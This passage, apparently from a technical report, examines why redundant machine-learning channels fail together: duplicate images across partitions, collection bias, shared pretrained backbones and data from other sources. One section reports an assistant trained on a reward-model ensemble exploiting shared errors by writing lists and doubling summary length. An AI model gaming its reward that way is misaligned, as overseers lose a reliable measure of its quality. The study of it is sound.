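If both copies have the right label, both channels learn to recognise the scene, which makes them less likely to fail on it together. If both copies have the same wrong label, both channels may give the same wrong answer on similar inputs, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. If the copies have different labels, as most of the identical images in ImageNet do, the channels will tend to disagree, which a fail-safe pair would detect.

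Lobandi and colleagues provide the best evidence for shared wrong labels. E-Waste-Bench contains 328,239 photographs of data-centre hardware in 24 classes. A vision-language model produced most of the training labels, and humans labelled the test set of nearly 10,000 images. The model's labels matched the human ones on only 66% of the test images, although Lobandi and colleagues had deliberately included many disputed images.

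The network was trained first without any near-duplicates of the test images, and then with them put back, which gave 37% of the test images a near-duplicate in training. Its accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points when measured against the human labels, and by 3.0 points against the model-made labels for the same images. If the whole 3.0-point gain came from the images with a near-duplicate, accuracy on those images rose by about eight points.

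Lobandi and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation. The labelling model tends to give near-duplicates the same label, whether right or wrong. A network that has memorised one copy therefore reproduces the model's label for the other, which raises its score if the model also labelled the test set. Memorising the copy doesn't help the network recognise the hardware. The comparison rests on a single training run, and they warn that differences below about one point between such runs mean little, but the 3.0-point gain is well above that.

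The same mechanism would operate between two training partitions. If a labelling model mislabels a network card as a storage controller in five copies of one photograph, a random split has a 94% chance of putting that error in both partitions. Both channels could then misread similar photographs in the same way. A grouped split would confine these copies to one channel, but if the labelling model mislabels such cards in general, the error could still reach both.

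None of these audits involved training two networks on separate partitions and comparing their errors, so they do not show how much crossing duplicates change the error correlation. The experiments on shared and separate data give a rough upper limit on the effect. If every record had an identical copy in the other half, with the same label, a random split would amount to training both channels on the same data with different seeds. In Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, replacing shared data with separate data removed at most about a quarter of the joint failures, so removing crossing duplicates should not remove more than that on the same task.

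Only a few per cent of the images in CIFAR-10 have duplicates, so duplicates can hardly explain the error correlation of 0.66 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between networks trained on disjoint data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed duplicates before training their denoisers, and the denoisers still converged to nearly the same function.

A direct test would need a pool with two near-identical records of every scene. In one arm, both channels would use the same N scenes, with each channel receiving one of the two records of each scene. In the other, each channel would receive one record from each of N scenes, with no scene used for both channels. Every network would train on N records of N different scenes, so any difference in joint failures between the arms would come from sharing scenes.

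### Test images that one channel has already seen

Near-duplicates can also distort measurements of dependence. Suppose that on new images each channel fails 10% of the time and both fail 6% of the time, so the probability that one channel fails given that the other has failed is 60%. Suppose also that half of the test images have one near-duplicate in the pool, and that a channel is always right on a test image if it trained on the near-duplicate.

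A random split gives each of these near-duplicates to one channel or the other. On the affected half of the test set, one channel is therefore always right, so the two never fail together. Over the whole test set, each channel fails on 7.5% of the images and both fail on 3%, which gives a measured conditional failure probability of 40%. This makes the channels look more independent than they are.

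If the near-duplicates come in large groups, both channels will have trained on a copy of each duplicated test image. Each channel then fails on 5% of the test images, and both fail on 3%. The measured conditional failure probability is correct, at 60%, but the measured joint failure probability is still half its true value.

The distortion would be slight at CIFAR-10's duplicate rate. But in E-Waste-Bench, dividing the images at random would have left 75% of the test images with a near-duplicate in training. A developer therefore has to keep every group of near-duplicates that contains a test image out of all the training partitions.

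### Building a grouped split

The procedures in E-Waste-Bench and in Larson and Leach's audit suggest the following steps:

1. Decide which records count as related. Besides near-duplicates, these might be all the images from one web page, one drive or one location.
2. Search the whole pool for near-duplicates, including within what will become a single partition. Compare the decoded pixels or embeddings instead of the files.
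3. Choose a threshold and inspect pairs on both sides of it.
4. Merge the matching pairs into groups, and look at the largest groups for signs that unrelated images have ended up together.
5. Set aside the groups for the test set.
6. Assign each remaining group, as a whole, to one partition at random, while keeping the partitions similar in size and in their mix of classes.
7. Measure the share of records in each partition that still have a near-duplicate in another partition or in the test set, preferably with a different embedding from the one used to form the groups.

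For the third step, Larson and Leach used labels as a check. If two matched images have different labels, either the match is false or the images were labelled inconsistently, so the share of such pairs is an upper limit on the rate of false matches. That share was at most 0.15% on five of the seven benchmarks they examined this way. For one collection they could also compare the underlying programs, and the matched images came from nearly identical files.

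The fourth step can go wrong through chaining. If image A matches B and B matches C, merging all matches puts A and C in one group even if they look nothing alike. An early version of E-Waste-Bench merged 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds into a single group this way. Lobandi and colleagues then required every image in a group to match the group's central image, differing in at most six of the 64 bits of their perceptual hash. This prevents chaining, but two similar images can fall into different groups because each matches a different centre. Larson and Leach kept the chained merging and relied on a stricter threshold of four bits.

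The measured drop in accuracy also depends on the threshold. On MaleVis, one of the malware benchmarks, removing near-duplicates and keeping each remaining group on one side of the train-test split lowered accuracy by 3.7 points when only images with the same perceptual hash counted as duplicates, and by 7.3 points when the hashes could differ in up to eight bits. With the four-bit threshold, accuracy fell by between 3.7 and 10.5 points on five of the seven benchmarks and did not change measurably on the other two.

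A grouped split raises each channel's error more than a random split does. Larson and Leach found that adding more copies of images already in the training set did not make their networks more accurate. Accuracy depended on the number of distinct groups. In a pool with five near-identical records of every scene, a random split leaves each half with 97% of the scenes, so it hardly separates the data. If error follows a power law in the number of scenes with an exponent of 0.3, the random split raises each channel's error by only about 1%. A grouped split leaves each channel with half of the scenes and raises its error by 23%.

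The number of records can therefore be a poor guide to what a split achieves. A million video frames may contain only a few thousand distinct scenes, and the break-even rule for splitting applies to the number of scenes.

Deleting the extra copies is usually unnecessary once the groups stay together. In E-Waste-Bench, training on a single image per group lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, perhaps because copies with different framing or watermarks carry some extra information. The drop comes from one training run and is close to the margin of error.

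### Drives, streets and days

Driving data should contain far more near-duplicates than the web photographs and malware images audited above. A car that waits at a red light for 30 seconds and saves ten frames per second produces 300 nearly identical images, and a random split by frame would put about 150 of them in each partition.

Keeping each drive whole solves this problem, but the same street can still appear in both partitions. If a fleet passes through a street on n drives, and the developer assigns the drives to two partitions at random, the street appears in both with probability 1 − 2^(1−n), the same formula as for near-duplicate records. For a street on a daily route, the probability is practically one. Both channels then train on the same junctions, signs and parked vehicles.

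Image comparison will miss many of these repetitions, because a street looks different at night, in rain or from the opposite lane. For a fleet, recorded positions identify repeated places more reliably than embeddings do. ImageNet has a similar case in its planetarium class, where Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation images show one building in Buenos Aires that also appears many times in the training set.

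Grouping by position runs into the chaining problem. Two drives that share a street belong in one group, a third drive that shares another street with either of them joins it, and soon the group covers the whole city. The developer can avoid this by dividing the map into areas and cutting each drive where it crosses a boundary. Frames recorded near a boundary show both areas, so the developer also has to discard the frames from a strip along it at least as wide as the cameras' viewing distance.

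But cutting the drives can put frames from one drive in different partitions. These frames show different streets but share the weather, the light and any fault in that car's camera on that day. To separate both places and days, the developer could assign areas and days independently to the two channels and keep only the frames whose area and day were assigned to the same channel. This discards about half of the pool, so each channel trains on a quarter of it. At an exponent of 0.3, each channel's error would be about 1.5 times its error with the whole pool, compared with 1.23 times if it trained on half the pool.

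A developer could instead split by time alone, giving one channel the earlier recordings and the other the later ones. Larson and Leach split malware images by date, though between training and test data. Only 2.3% of the later test images had a near-duplicate in the earlier training data, compared with about 18% after a random split. The network's accuracy was 21% after the split by date and 45% after the random split. They note that this gap combines the loss of near-duplicates with the difficulty of newer malware. Splitting driving data by date would also change what each channel learns. If one channel trained only on summer recordings and the other only on winter ones, each would probably be weaker in the season it had not seen. Streets on regular routes would still appear in both partitions.

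Larger groups separate the channels more thoroughly, but leave fewer groups to split. A city may have thousands of streets but only a dozen districts, and a random split of those districts can give one channel most of the motorways or all of the tram lines. If a fleet operates in two cities and its data is grouped by city, each channel would learn from a different city.

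## Biases and pretrained weights that every partition inherits

Two channels trained on data from different cities can still share the fleet's cameras, upload rules and labelling guide. Each can cause collection bias, meaning that the way people gathered, filtered or labelled the data makes the pool differ systematically from the world.

A fleet records only the roads its customers use, at the hours they drive. A camera behind the windscreen cannot see a child crouching in front of the bumper. To save bandwidth, a car might upload a clip only when the driver brakes hard or the onboard network has low confidence in its output. The pool then contains few examples of objects that the network missed with high confidence and the driver passed without braking hard, although these would be especially useful. If someone later deletes blurred frames, they also remove much of the footage of heavy rain.

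A random split reproduces these biases in every partition. If 1,000 of a million frames show snow, each half gets about 500 of them, give or take about 16. If no frame shows snow, neither half has any, and both channels have the kind of blind spot that caused nearly all the joint failures in the earlier calculation. A grouped split lets the proportions vary more but cannot remove a bias present in every group.

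### Naming the dataset an image came from

One can test whether two image collections differ systematically by training a classifier to tell which collection an image came from. If both were fair samples of the same world, the classifier would do no better than chance on new images. Torralba and Efros introduced this test as "Name That Dataset" in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). Using hand-designed image features, their simple classifier told 12 widely used datasets apart well above chance. They also found that a model trained on one dataset tended to do badly on the others.

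Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied datasets. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on three of them: YFCC (100 million Flickr photographs), CC (12 million captioned web images) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). A network they trained on a million images from each correctly identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

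Liu and He's control experiment in effect tested a random split. They drew three non-overlapping sets of images at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell the sets apart. When the sets were small, the network memorised the set each training image belonged to, but it was right on about 33% of held-out images. With 100,000 images per set, it could not learn even the training images.

Liu and He describe the three random sets as unbiased, but they are unbiased only relative to one another. Each has whatever bias YFCC has. If a developer runs the test on two partitions and gets chance accuracy, the result is good evidence that the partitions have the same collection bias, not that they have none. It also cannot rule out small differences, since one partition might contain three images of overturned lorries and the other none, and a test on ordinary held-out images would not detect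 this.

The test also detects common origins. Liu and He tried all 20 combinations of three datasets from a list of six, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them. The other four, at 63% to 72%, are the only ones that contain both DataComp and LAION. Both come from Common Crawl, and the makers of both used the network CLIP to keep images that match their captions. Two datasets can therefore be more like partitions of one pool than their separate publication suggests.

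These differences affect what networks learn. Liu and He trained one network without labels on each of the six datasets. Each network had the lowest loss of the six on the dataset it was trained on.

### Scene content and processing traces

To find out what the network recognised, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed different kinds of information from the images of the same three datasets and retrained the classifier each time. Their training was shorter, so accuracy on unaltered images was 82.0% rather than 84.7%.

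| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0% |
| Only fine detail (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| The image after compression and reconstruction by another network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of every pixel | 73.1% |
| Only coarse structure (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| A map of object types, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| A long written description | 66.1% |
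| Boxes with the names of the objects | 61.9% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

No single property accounts for the differences between the datasets. The written descriptions are the clearest evidence that the datasets differ in content, because they contain no pixels. YFCC has more outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has more digital graphics. YFCC's images are also darker.

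Synthetic images inherit these biases too. Zeng and colleagues trained an image generator on each dataset, and a classifier correctly identified the generator's training set for 77.6% of the generated images. A developer who tries to fill gaps in a pool with images from a generator trained on that pool may therefore only add more of what the pool already contains.

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that the test mostly detects traces of image processing. The datasets contain images of different sizes, and resizing them all to 224 × 224 pixels leaves marks that depend on the original size. Liu and He had blurred the images and added noise to rule out low-level clues, but Saleknia and Sabokrou object that this leaves the marks largely intact.

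To test this, they gave three trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels. The classifiers attributed 75–83% of them to DataComp, which has many images of about that size. For textures of 640 × 640 pixels, a common size in CC, the most frequent answer was CC. In another test, they shrank all images to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged them to 224 × 224. The classifiers' accuracy on real images fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

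They also trained classifiers on only the difference between each image and a copy resized to 224 × 224 and back. Accuracy rose to between 88% and 89%. This result is harder to interpret, because the difference also contains the edges of objects, and Zeng and colleagues found that outlines alone give 73% accuracy.

As another measure, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three clusters by their embeddings from the network DINOv2, without using the dataset names. The clusters matched the datasets for only 47% of the images. This figure may be too low, because clustering follows the largest differences between images, such as animals versus buildings, and two datasets can have quite different contents without forming separate clusters. A simple classifier trained on the same embeddings reached 67%, which may be too high because the embeddings retain some information about resolution.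 The datasets therefore differ in content, but 84.7% probably overstates the difference.

A processing trace can cause redundant channels to fail together, just as a missing scene can. All partitions of a fleet's pool may have the same lens, resolution and compression. If a software update changes how the camera resizes its images, both channels receive unfamiliar input on the same day. The distinction between processing traces and scene content matters more when a developer uses the test to judge whether a second source of data is different. A high score may reflect only a different file format, so the developer should first process both sources in the same way.

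### How a filter shaped ImageNet

Dataset classification detects a bias without identifying the step that caused it. Researchers have traced one bias in ImageNet to the people who checked its images. ImageNet's creators searched the web for pictures of each class, and paid workers then selected the ones that showed the class.

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet without the step in which people look at the images. They searched LAION's 400 million captions for the names of ImageNet's classes and kept an image if its caption was also close enough to the dictionary definition of the class. The second condition excludes Puma shoes from the cougar class, for example. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 classes.

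LAIONet's images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost two thirds of the classes. Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet, and did worst in the classes where LAIONet was more varied. Weighting each class by how common it is in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to the information used to select the images. A caption such as "our dog at the beach" gives little information about the pose, light or background, so selecting by caption cannot strongly favour particular views. Workers who see the picture can prefer clear, typical views. If this explanation is right, ImageNet should look more like LAIONet when the workers are less strict. They checked this with three later test sets that differ in how many workers had accepted each image. The sets with less agreement were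 more varied and closer to LAIONet.

LAIONet is not a neutral sample either. CLIP had already filtered LAION, and nobody checked every label, so wrong labels may explain some of the lost accuracy. Shirali and Hardt found that CLIP's accuracy on the two datasets differed by no more than two points. This is somewhat reassuring, although CLIP also helped select the images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the three test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, using Flickr images from the same period, the same instructions and the same marketplace for workers, and then tested published networks on 10,000 new images.

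Every model lost accuracy, and most lost between 10 and 14 points. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%, and an older method without a deep network from 35.1% to 24.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. On 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, the models lost 3 to 15 points, and the most accurate ones lost the least.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on how often workers had selected the images. In the main test set, an average of 73% of the workers who saw an image had selected it for its class. In a second set the average was 85%, and the models lost only about 3 points. In a third it was 93%, and they gained about 2. All three sets came from the same candidates, and the researchers had removed incorrect images from each. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later pointed out that selection rates estimated from a limited number of workers are only approximate.

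The common loss means that a held-out test set from the same collection would have overstated the accuracy of both channels in a redundant system. But accuracy alone does not show whether two networks fail on the same images. Suppose two channels as accurate as ResNet-152 have an error correlation ρ of 0.6 on both test sets. Their joint failure probability would rise from 15% on the old images to 24% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues did not report such figures for ImageNet, though they mention that the convolutional networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10.

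Neither study trained networks on separate partitions, but the workers filtered the images before any split, so a random half of ImageNet has the same bias as the whole. A developer who wants more variety has to change the filter. Shirali and Hardt recommend choosing images by a short description instead of by the images themselves. For a fleet, the equivalent might be selecting clips by time, place and weather before anyone views them.

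### A shared backbone

Many developers start a perception network from a backbone, a network already trained on a large general dataset, rather than from random weights. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own task. If both channels start from the same backbone, they share all of its training data, even if their fine-tuning partitions are disjoint.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives a formula for how much a shared backbone raises the probability of joint failure. Let q_B(x) be the probability that a network fine-tuned from backbone B fails on input x, and suppose that the fine-tuning runs are otherwise independent. Two channels with the same backbone fail together with probability E_B[q_B(x)²], where E_B averages over the backbones that pretraining could have produced. If the backbones are trained independently, the probability is (E_B[q_B(x)])².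 The difference is the variance of q_B(x) over backbones, which has the same form as the term for a shared training sample.

For example, suppose that one backbone in ten makes fine-tuned networks fail on some kind of scene with probability 0.9, and that the others cause no failures on it. Each channel then fails on such scenes with probability 0.09. Two channels with separate backbones fail together with probability 0.0081. If they share a backbone, that probability is 0.081, ten times as high. *Monoculture Robust Learning* points out that repeating the fine-tuning generally cannot repair a blind spot that comes from the backbone.

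Image classifiers show a modest effect of this kind. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds and fine-tuned them on three other tasks. They compared ensembles of five networks that all started from the same pretrained backbone with ensembles whose members each started from a different one.

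| Task | Ensemble error, one backbone | Ensemble error, five backbones |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| SUN-397 (types of scene) | 37.8% | 35.4% |

(The backbones in this table learned from labelled images. Backbones pretrained without labels gave similar results.)

Using separate backbones removed between 4% and 8% of the ensemble's errors. Networks from the same backbone remained so similar that averaging the weights of two of them still produced an accurate network. Changing the training schedule to push them further apart eventually made the individual networks worse. However, all the backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, so the experiment varied the seed but left ImageNet's selection bias in place. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) also varied the pretraining data and backbone size, and found that differences in pretraining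 made better ensembles than differences in fine-tuning when the new task had few examples.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning varied separately

The most thorough comparison used reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to train the language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five backbones at each of three sizes. Backbones of the same size differed only in their seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each backbone five times on the same data with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

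The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. To see how often they agreed on new answers, Eisenstein and colleagues had each one choose the best of 16 answers from a language model. The table shows how often two reward models chose the same answer, which would happen 6% of the time by chance.

| Weights in the backbone | Summaries, same backbone | Summaries, different backbones | Assistant's answers, same backbone | Assistant's answers, different backbones |
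|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
| 770 million | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

A new pretraining seed produced much more disagreement than a new fine-tuning seed, although the gap was smaller for the largest backbones. Ensembles with more disagreement also chose better summaries. Summaries chosen by one of the largest reward models beat the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. Ensembles of these models raised this to 87.3% when the members shared one backbone and 90.0% when they used five different ones. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, separate backbones made little difference.

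Some errors survived in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score highly with the ensemble with five backbones, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the answers far from the reward models' training data, where the models all extrapolate in the same wrong way. The models also shared the same preference data and source of web text, and the experiment doesn't separate these influences.

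Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on non-overlapping sets of human preferences, a setup that closely resembles two channels with disjoint partitions. They used one model to train an assistant and the other to check the result. Both reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this limited the pair's diversity, so the check may have understated how far the assistant was exploiting errors in the first model.

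These experiments did not include fine-tuning on disjoint data, so they show that the backbone matters more than the fine-tuning seed, but not how it compares with the choice of partition. Testing that would require combining shared and separate backbones with shared and disjoint fine-tuning data, and counting the joint failures in all four arrangements.

Comparisons of existing models offer weaker evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one collection of test results, the average over pairs was 60%. For two Llama models, one of which builds on a relative of the other, it was 97%, so comparing their answers would reveal almost none of their joint errors. More accurate models also generally had more correlated errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) infers that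 errors in backbones carry over to fine-tuned models from the fact that error rates on different tasks rise and fall together as the backbone changes. That pattern shows that some backbones are better than others, but not that models with the same backbone fail on the same inputs.

### When a shared backbone helps

A pretrained backbone can also supply what the data pool lacks. In a second set of experiments, Bommasani and colleagues expected models with a common backbone to fail the same people more often than models without one. They trained one model to detect earrings in photographs of celebrities and another to detect necklaces. They trained some pairs from random starting weights and built others on CLIP, either fine-tuning all of it or training only a final layer.

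The pairs trained from random weights had the highest homogenisation ratio, though Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite. They conjecture that these models learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training data prevented this in the other pairs. Among the pairs that used CLIP, those with an unchanged backbone had a higher ratio than the fine-tuned ones.

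Experiments with text gave a similar ordering. Four classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa failed together most when RoBERTa stayed unchanged. But fine-tuning all of its weights gave about the same ratio as a method that leaves 99.92% of them unchanged, so the share of common weights predicts dependence poorly. The text experiments had no version without a backbone. As in the experiments on training data, the models in each set did different tasks. The four tasks also used different texts, so failures could be compared only between groups of people.

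If the pool contains no overturned lorries but the backbone's training data does, sharing that backbone may make both channels better at recognising them. But both channels also share the weakness wherever the backbone represents something badly. Giving each channel a different backbone could keep much of the benefit and reduce the shared weaknesses, provided that the backbones' training data differ. A backbone trained on LAION and one trained on DataComp might not differ enough.

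## Data from other fleets, regions and sensors

A second source of data helps if it covers what the first one missed. The overlap between the gaps in real sources has to be measured, and researchers have done this for image datasets and for the products of different companies. There is much less evidence for regions, fleets and physical sensors.

### Classifiers trained on different datasets

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers with a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They grouped the classifiers by whether they differed from it in seed, training settings such as the learning rate, architecture, training objective or dataset. Their main comparison used only networks with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in accuracy could not explain the results. For each pair, they recorded the share of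 ImageNet test images that exactly one of the two networks classified correctly.

The table shows some of these pairs. The values of ρ and the share of common errors are calculated from the published figures, assuming the ResNet-50 is 76.5% accurate.

| Second network | Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Its accuracy | Exactly one right | ρ | Share of the ResNet-50's errors it also gets wrong | Accuracy of the pair |
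|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Seed | 76.2% | 8.5% | 0.76 | 83% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50 with heavy dropout | Training settings | 74.5% | 10.6% | 0.72 | 82% | 76.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 76.9% | 11.4% | 0.68 | 75% | 78.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 74.6% | 14.7% | 0.60 | 73% | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6% | 12.8% | 0.65 | 75% | 78.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | Architecture, and a larger version of ImageNet | 77.9% | 12.5% | 0.65 | 71% | 79.7% |
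| CLIP-S | Dataset and objective | 75.7% | 16.9% | 0.54 | 66% | 80.4% |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Dataset and objective | 76.6% | 21.4% | 0.40 | 54% | 83.2% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Dataset and objective | 75.5% | 23.0% | 0.37 | 53% | 83.4% |

CLIP and ALIGN learned to match web images with their captions. A zero-shot classifier compares an image with the written class names, without training on ImageNet's labels.

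Networks that differed more shared fewer errors. A second ResNet-50, trained with a new seed, repeated 83% of the first one's errors. ALIGN repeated 53%, which is still about twice the 24.5% expected if the errors were independent. Averaging the outputs of the ResNet-50 and ALIGN raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, compared with less than one point for two ResNet-50s.

Part of the gain came from the correct network's confidence. When only one network is right, the pair's average is right only if that network is confident enough. By a rough calculation from the table, the average was right on about 61% of such images with two ResNet-50s and 82% with the ResNet-50 and ALIGN. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues first had to rescale each network's confidence to make the two comparable.

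The networks also specialised by class, with CLIP-S doing better on human-made objects and the ResNet-50 on animals and other natural subjects. Networks with different architectures but trained on the same data showed no such specialisation. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that it arose because different people collected CLIP's data in a very different way.

But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the dataset. CLIP and ALIGN also used a different training objective and far more data, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues changed the architecture and training settings to suit each dataset. ViT-S/16 was trained on a larger version of ImageNet with an ordinary supervised objective, and its ρ of 0.65 is within the range for networks that differed only in architecture. More data from much the same collection process therefore seems to have added little independence.

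The calculated correlations are also approximate. An appendix lists 7,154 images that two ResNet-50s both misclassified and 5,192 that the ResNet-50 and CLIP-S both misclassified. These counts are lower than the accuracies imply for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which is about 9,700 for the first pair. In both sets of figures, networks that differ more share fewer errors.

### The effect of sharing labels

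Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested several of these networks with and without training on ImageNet's labels. For CLIP and ALIGN, this training added only a final layer. For BiT, which was pretrained on the labelled collection JFT, it was ordinary fine-tuning, and the version without ImageNet training translated JFT's classes into ImageNet's. The table gives each version's results when paired with the ResNet-50, again calculated from the published figures.

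| Network | Error without ImageNet labels | ρ | Both wrong | Error with ImageNet labels | ρ | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 24.5% | 0.37 | 12.5% | 15.3% | 0.48 | 11.0% |
| CLIP-L | 23.4% | 0.40 | 12.8% | 15.0% | 0.50 | 11.0% |
| CLIP-S | 36.8% | 0.40 | 16.8% | 24.3% | 0.54 | 15.5% |
| BiT | 34.4% | 0.35 | 15.2% | 17.2% | 0.52 | 12.4% |

In all four cases, training on the same labels as the ResNet-50 raised the error correlation, ρ, but lowered the joint failure probability. A developer who chose the pair with the lowest ρ would have paired the ResNet-50 with BiT without ImageNet labels. That pair fails together more often than three of the four pairs in which the second model was trained on ImageNet labels.

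The figures for BiT, which learned from labels, also suggest that a low correlation doesn't require a caption-based objective. But translating JFT's classes into ImageNet's probably added some errors, which would lower ρ without making BiT any better at recognising what the ResNet-50 misses.

The fall in joint failures may not carry over to the road. ImageNet's training and test images share the same labelling conventions, so if a convention is wrong, both channels learn the mistake and the test counts it as correct.

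### Products of different companies

Companies that develop their products separately may also have separate data. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. They used 2020 to 2022 records of three services' performance on each of eleven datasets, covering emotions in faces, spoken commands and the sentiment of reviews. The table shows six of these datasets, with the last two columns calculated from the published error rates.

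| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | As a share of the best service's errors | Multiple of the independent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET (faces) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 17.8% | 64% | 6 |
| FER+ (faces) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 6.6% | 42% | 4 |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 53% | About 260 |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | 13% | About 200 |
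| WAIMAI (reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 59% | 22 |
| IMDB (reviews) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 32% | 3 |

On most of the datasets, two further services from other companies corrected only about half of the best service's errors. The IMDB result looks better than it is because the third service was wrong 48.4% of the time on a task with two answers, which is hardly better than random guessing. Random guessing would also be right on half of the inputs where the first two services both failed, but it would not make a useful channel.

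When one service improved from one year to the next, the inputs it newly got right were usually ones that at least one of the other two services had already got right. Only 10% of the improvement was on inputs that both other services got wrong, although these made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. For example, Amazon's service corrected 303 errors on the WAIMAI reviews, and none of them was a joint failure. A single channel can therefore become more accurate without making a redundant system much safer.

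Wrong test labels would exaggerate the dependence, because three services that all gave the right answer would be counted as failing together. Toups and colleagues looked at faces from FER+ that all three services misclassified and did not find them hard to label, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute the whole task of reading emotions from faces. The companies' training data are not public, so the results do not show whether the shared errors came from shared data.

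Language models from different companies also tend to fail on the same problems. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models available in October 2025, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, on 500 everyday calculations. The models got 45% to 63% of them right. The correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers, which is the same as ρ, ranged from 0.38 for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. At these error rates, even a ρ of 0.38 means that ChatGPT-5 failed on about 75% of the problems that Gemini got wrong, compared with 51% if their errors were independent.

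Some of this correlation may come from the scoring. Herambourg and colleagues accepted an answer only if it matched an online calculator's result to the displayed precision. One problem asked for a puppy's adult weight, and a model that used a different rule of thumb from the calculator's was marked wrong. Several models could fail such a problem together without sharing a misconception.

Another study found much higher correlations, which are mostly uninformative about redundancy. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its estimate minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three act as one forecaster with noise.

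But both errors in a pair contain the same outcome, which correlates them even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the answers are yes and two forecasters give independent random estimates with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. This is higher than any of the three measured values.

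All three models in Spiro's study overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is the study's better evidence for a common weakness. Spiro suggests overlapping web text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

### Other regions and fleets

Research on driving data from several regions has mostly measured accuracy. Wang and colleagues (2020) tested 3D object detectors trained on driving data from Germany on data from the United States, and vice versa. Accuracy fell sharply, mainly because cars differ in size between the two countries, and a simple correction for average car size recovered much of the loss. Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*, cite similar work by Sanchez and colleagues,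 who found that detectors trained on one dataset from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, did poorly on others.

A loss of accuracy shows that the regions' data differ, but it does not show that channels trained in different regions fail on different inputs. Suppose that, on inputs from region A, a channel trained there fails 2% of the time and a channel trained in region B fails 10% of the time. The probability that both fail on the same input could then be anywhere from zero to 2%. If it is 2%, the second channel fails on every input where the first one fails, so it adds no protection.

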